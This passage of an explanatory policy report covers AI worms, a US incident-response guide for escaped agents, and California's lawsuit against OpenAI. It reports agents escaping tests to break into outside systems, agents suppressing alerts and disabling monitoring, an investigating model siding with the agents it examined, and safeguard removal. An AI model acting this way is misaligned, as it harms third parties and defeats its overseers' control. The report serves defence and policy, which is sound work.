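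Japan has given the power to the state instead. Under its active cyber defence law of May 2025, the police and, in the most serious cases, the armed forces may enter and disable servers being used for an attack, including servers abroad. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission. The law does not let companies do this.

Weaver and Ellis warn that a government acting abroad is still subject to the law of the country where the computer is located, and that a country whose systems are seriously damaged might treat even a well-meant worm as an act of war.

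### Why retaliation tends to hit victims

An attack's source address usually identifies the machine that sent it, but not who controls that machine. Criminals prefer to work from hijacked computers because these hide them, cost nothing and often belong to organisations that defenders are reluctant to block. In the mass credential theft that Mandiant investigated, the agents worked from the first victim's cloud. AI worms would make attacks from hijacked machines more common, because each compromised machine becomes part of the worm's "own infrastructure", as CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto puts it.

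Hugging Face faced this problem in July, because the intruding agents were working from a Modal customer's hijacked system. Attacking that system would have damaged another victim's property and left the agents free to move elsewhere. Hugging Face turned instead to Modal, which had the right and the ability to cut the system off.

Retaliation also achieves little against a large botnet. Disabling 1,000 of the two million devices in a botnet the size of Kimwolf would reduce its strength by 0.05%, and the devices would belong to innocent households that had bought cheap television boxes. Taking over the servers that control a botnet is more effective, but those may be hijacked too. Agents that retaliated automatically would probably hit more victims, since attackers can deliberately trigger false alarms.

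### What an AI agent would change

An AI agent might avoid some of the damage the older programs caused. BrickerBot had a fixed list of repairs and wiped the device if they all failed. An agent could identify an unfamiliar device, look up its manual and find a setting that closes the flaw without breaking anything. If it found that the device was part of a hospital monitor, it could stop and look for someone to tell. Unlike Welchia, it could also notice that its own traffic was slowing the network.

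The same freedom makes an agent harder to test. Suppose a team tries a conventional removal tool on 3,000 devices and breaks none. The true failure rate could still be about 0.1%, since at that rate the test had a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of showing no failures. Across two million similar devices, that would mean 2,000 broken ones. The team would at least know what the tool was going to do, whereas an agent might take different steps on each device and encounter device models that were not in the test. It might also treat another defender's agent as an intruder, as the Claude agents did when they fought over Anthropic's server.

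In October 2026, after Anthropic's report on television boxes, Chris Inglis suggested that AI worms could serve good purposes. He had been deputy director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence agency, and President Biden's National Cyber Director. In an article carried by Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine website, he said that recent events had settled whether such worms were plausible, and that the better question was "how we will employ them, counter them" or combine them with other technologies. The article contains no example of a good purpose.

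Other experts in the article doubted that AI worms mattered much. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne dismissed Anthropic's work as "nifty stunt hacking". Jonas Guan, who helped build the Toronto worm, said that Anthropic's version moved very slowly and that defenders could detect and block worms at several points. Both were talking about malicious worms, but their criticisms apply equally to Inglis's idea. A slow counter-worm would lose the race that Weaver and Ellis simulated, and the security software that blocks hostile worms would block a friendly one too. The model that managed the copying in Anthropic's test was also far too large for the cheap devices that most need cleaning.

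Criminals could also capture a copy of a friendly AI worm, as Bontchev feared with good viruses, and give it a new goal. If the worm carried an open-weight model, the model's safeguards would offer little protection. Chris Canal told Engadget that in his company's work with the research non-profit FAR.AI, "basically any strategy you Google" for removing a model's safeguards worked.

It would be more sensible to use the agent's adaptability before anything reaches a stranger's machine. In a laboratory, an agent could study hundreds of router models and write a small removal tool for each. People could test the tools on real devices, and a court could approve their use on a list of infected addresses. Each tool would do one known thing and not copy itself. This process would be too slow for a worm that spreads in hours, but many botnets survive for months or years, which leaves time for testing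 and court approval.

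## Governments, liability and the rules for responding to hostile agents

A company attacked by an agent may not strike back outside its own network, but it can protect its systems, warn others and seek compensation. As of December 2026, the main US advice on handling escaped agents is voluntary, and the law that protects companies when they warn one another is close to expiring. California has only just asked a court to hold an AI developer responsible for what its agents did.

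### The October guide, applied to an invented escape

On 16 October, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a guide to handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their orders. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. The guide sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Its title uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI because a recent executive order told US agencies to use the new term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

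Suppose a developer is testing whether a new agent can cut the running costs of a simulated warehouse. On Saturday night the agent discovers that it can reach the internet through the server that supplies its software updates. It finds a furniture maker's password online, logs in to the company's cloud account and runs extra calculations there.

The developer has the best chance of preventing this before the test. The first practice is to limit the agent's access to what the task requires, run it on machines that the developer discards afterwards, and let it reach only a short list of internet addresses through a monitored gateway. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so the developer should have looked for routes such as the update server. The second practice is to prepare the staff, with drills, a severity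 scale, external auditors and a way for outsiders to report problems. Senior leaders should accept the risk before the test begins.

To detect an escape, the developer monitors the model's reasoning and output, the scaffold, the machine and the network. It can also plant canaries, such as a fake password in a folder the agent has no reason to open, which raise an alarm when used. The fourth practice is to protect the monitors, because an agent may interfere with them. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

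Once the alarm sounds, the developer should automatically stop the agent, pause similar agents and cancel any passwords the agents obtained. Waiting for a person to act can cause harmful delay. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes on 20 September, but that the training run continued for two more hours until staff intervened.

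The developer also has to preserve evidence, including the model's parameters, its logs and the actions that the scaffold blocked. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that people should verify the key facts and have a model from a different family cross-check them. This advice is sensible, given that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to side with the agents it was investigating in July.

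Before restarting the test, the developer rebuilds the system and replays the agent's actions to see whether the new controls would have caught it. If the escape happened during training, the developer must also avoid penalizing the model only when a monitor detects an escape, because that could train the model to escape less visibly.

The last three practices concern reporting. The developer tells the furniture maker and the cloud company, files any reports the law requires, and shares further details with the NIST and NSA centres that study such incidents. It then tells the public where appropriate.

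### Who the guide leaves out

The guide covers only out-of-scope actions. The agencies define an incident by an agent's "uninstructed" actions, and they count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed. The break-in at the furniture maker would therefore fall outside the definition if the agent's operator had ordered it, or if a stranger's hidden text had sent the agent there.

That distinction helps a developer choose the right fix, but the furniture maker has the same problem whatever the cause. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga complains that the guide is written for AI laboratories, although about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four laboratories disclosed between July and October had reached outsiders. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach, and Google took about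 four months to confirm one by its Gemini model.

The complaint is fair but a little overstated, since the guide does call for developers to notify victims, and companies under attack can already use NIST's general incident guidance. NIST plans to revise that guidance for AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunctions.

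In May, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand advised organisations to introduce AI agents gradually, monitor them closely and keep people in charge, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026).

### Warning other targets

Suppose a power company sees an agent trying stolen passwords on its network. It could send the agent's internet addresses and methods to other power companies and the government within minutes. Its lawyers might object that the company's logs contain customers' private data, that rivals who exchange information can break competition law, or that someone could sue.

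The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA) addresses most of these objections. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists its protections for privacy and commercial secrets, its exemption from competition law, and its authority to monitor networks and use defensive measures. The Act's definition of a defensive measure excludes breaking into or seriously damaging someone else's system, so it does not allow a victim to strike back.

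The law lapsed in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, and the current extension runs until 11 December 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has held up a longer renewal over free-speech concerns. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, but MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in November that the Senate had not begun debating its own version.

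If the law lapses, companies can still warn one another, but they lose its protection. Congress made its February renewal retroactive, which helped companies that had kept sharing during the gap. But a lawyer who has to approve a warning can't rely on Congress doing that again. Even a one-day delay would matter, because agents can steal passwords on a mass scale in less than six hours. A lapse would also threaten Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and patch flaws together. Industry groups say the clearinghouse depends on the law.

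### The White House task force and the senators

The White House set up an AI task force in early October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to report, according to Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*. Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027.

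On 12 November, Trump's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that AI companies had often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them.

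The 2015 law can't solve that problem, because it makes sharing safer but doesn't require it. A power company usually gains from warning others, since they may warn it next time. A developer that reports its own escaped agent invites bad publicity and lawsuits, so it probably needs to be required to report by a deadline. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that the administration hasn't announced such a requirement.

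The task force also lacks CISA, the agency that already works with the owners of power grids and water systems. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) said this could make it harder for the group to work with those owners. The omission is odd because the October guide directs developers to CISA for cybersecurity reports that the law requires.

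On 18 November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton that AI was making it easier to find and exploit software flaws and that "our defences are not keeping pace". They asked for faster development and deployment of defensive AI tools and for strong security standards for agents. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that their examples included flaws AI had found in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. In October, government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline after researchers disclosed critical PHP flaws.

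The PHP case is better evidence for the senators' alarm than for their remedy. Defenders already have tools that find flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, as Anthropic's backlog of unpatched reports shows. Funding maintainers, and the small organisations that have to install their patches, would probably do more good than another scanner.

### Who pays the furniture maker?

If an agent damages the furniture maker's systems, the company's chances of recovering its losses depend heavily on who was behind the agent.

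If a criminal tells an agent to break into computers, US anti-hacking law applies much as it would if he had used an ordinary program. He probably couldn't escape blame by pointing out that the agent chose the victim, because he intended it to break into somebody's computer. But finding him is difficult, and a court can't order an unknown person to pay. Investigators haven't publicly named any of the individual operators behind the criminal agents of 2025 and 2026.

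If the agent escaped from a developer's test, the furniture maker knows whom to sue. But criminal hacking law generally requires intent, and the furniture maker can't easily show that anyone meant to break in. A civil claim would be more promising. It would depend largely on whether the developer could have foreseen the escape and took reasonable precautions.

The third possibility is LLMjacking, where a criminal ran the agent on somebody else's model and the model's owner is also a victim. The furniture maker could argue that the owner was careless to leave a powerful model open to the internet, but a court would first have to decide whether the owner owed any duty to a stranger. The argument looks stronger against a company that ignored repeated warnings about its server than against a family with an infected television box.

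Little settled guidance exists on how to divide blame among these parties. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. Contracts can settle some of this in advance, and workshop participants wanted clearer terms on what vendors must do and whom they must notify. But the furniture maker has no contract with the developer whose agent broke in.

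### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The first major test of a developer's responsibility began on 16 November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

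California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also alleges a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. On the nuisance claim, the state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

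OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 such incidents public by the time of the lawsuit. Although the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, the gap helps California's argument that OpenAI had not told the public how often its tests went wrong.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that California was singling out the company for a problem that all the major AI companies had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising agents that depart from its instructions.

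The fact that agents have also escaped from other companies' tests is a weak defence if the whole industry was careless. In a 1932 American case, the owners of two tugboats lost barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios then, but the court still held the owners responsible, because an entire trade can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. That was a negligence case, and California's claims are different, but OpenAI may face a similar objection.

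The warning signs of May and June strengthen California's claim that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. Hugging Face reported that the agents reached only five customer datasets, so the state has to rely heavily on the harm a worse escape might do to the public.

National Law Review expects the October guide's voluntary practices to become a benchmark in later cases for whether a developer acted reasonably. They aren't a fair benchmark for conduct in July, before they were published, although many repeat older advice about limiting access and monitoring networks.

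California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be at most $400,000. The court could reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. Even so, an order controlling how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the fine.

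IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported after California filed the lawsuit that no court had ruled on either claim. The lawsuit would not compensate the furniture maker, because the state is suing on behalf of the public.

### What European law covers

The European Union has binding rules, while the United States has mostly voluntary ones. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that put the most powerful general-purpose models on the European market must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice agree to send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

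These duties fit a public product better than an experiment. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the July attack. But the Act's preamble calls for managing risks throughout a model's life, so the AI Office could argue that some duties begin before release.

An EU directive that treats software, including AI, as a product is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product will be able to claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a European furniture maker would need some other ground for its claim.

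The larger weakness is that the AI Act works mainly through documents and reports. It gives no EU body a way to monitor agents in real time, and a six-hour attack would be over long before the five-day reporting deadline. The target and national cybersecurity teams would have to detect it.

Those defenders also rely heavily on American models. After the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, European organisations had good reason to worry that a decision in Washington could disable their defences. The AI Act lets the EU set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it does not let the EU force a company to supply one. Running an open-weight model on a European server would avoid this dependence, though the model would be some months behind the best closed ones.

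### Registering and signing agents

Website owners could more easily decide what to allow an agent to do if they knew who operated it. Digital signatures are one way to identify the operator. The operator registers with a trusted organisation and receives a secret key for the agent, and anyone can look up the matching public key. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. If the agent misbehaves, the website's owner knows whom to contact, and the organisation can cancel the key.

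The benefit of signing requests depends on how many honest operators take part. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a website in a day and ten of them are hostile. If half of the honest agents sign their requests and none of the hostile ones do, only about 2% of the unsigned agents are hostile, and blocking them all would mostly hurt innocent people. If 95% of the honest agents sign, about 17% of the unsigned ones are hostile. If 99% sign, about half are, and a website could reasonably give unsigned agents much less access.

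Identifying agents is also useful inside a company. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that is working through several online services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If each agent has its own short-lived login, the company can cancel that login everywhere at once without locking out its staff. Mitiga's executive also recommends this, along with logs that the agent cannot alter. His company sells security products, but the advice follows from the fact that agents act through the access their owners give them.

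A malicious operator would avoid registering under his own name. He could steal an honest operator's key or register through a front company. He could also make his agent look like a person using an ordinary browser. A state could issue its spies whatever identities they needed.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that an agent is safe. If an attacker hijacks the librarian's agent with hidden text, every request it makes will still carry the library's valid signature. An agent that exceeds its orders would also pass a signature check. The signature would at least lead the victim to someone who can turn the agent off. Shambaugh could not find such a person when MJ Rathbun attacked him.

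Registration also has drawbacks for honest people. A registry that links every agent to a named person could reveal what a journalist or a political dissident was researching, and a hobbyist might not want to hand over identity papers to run a harmless program. Websites could limit these drawbacks by letting unsigned agents read public pages and asking for a signature only before an agent spends money, changes records or submits code.
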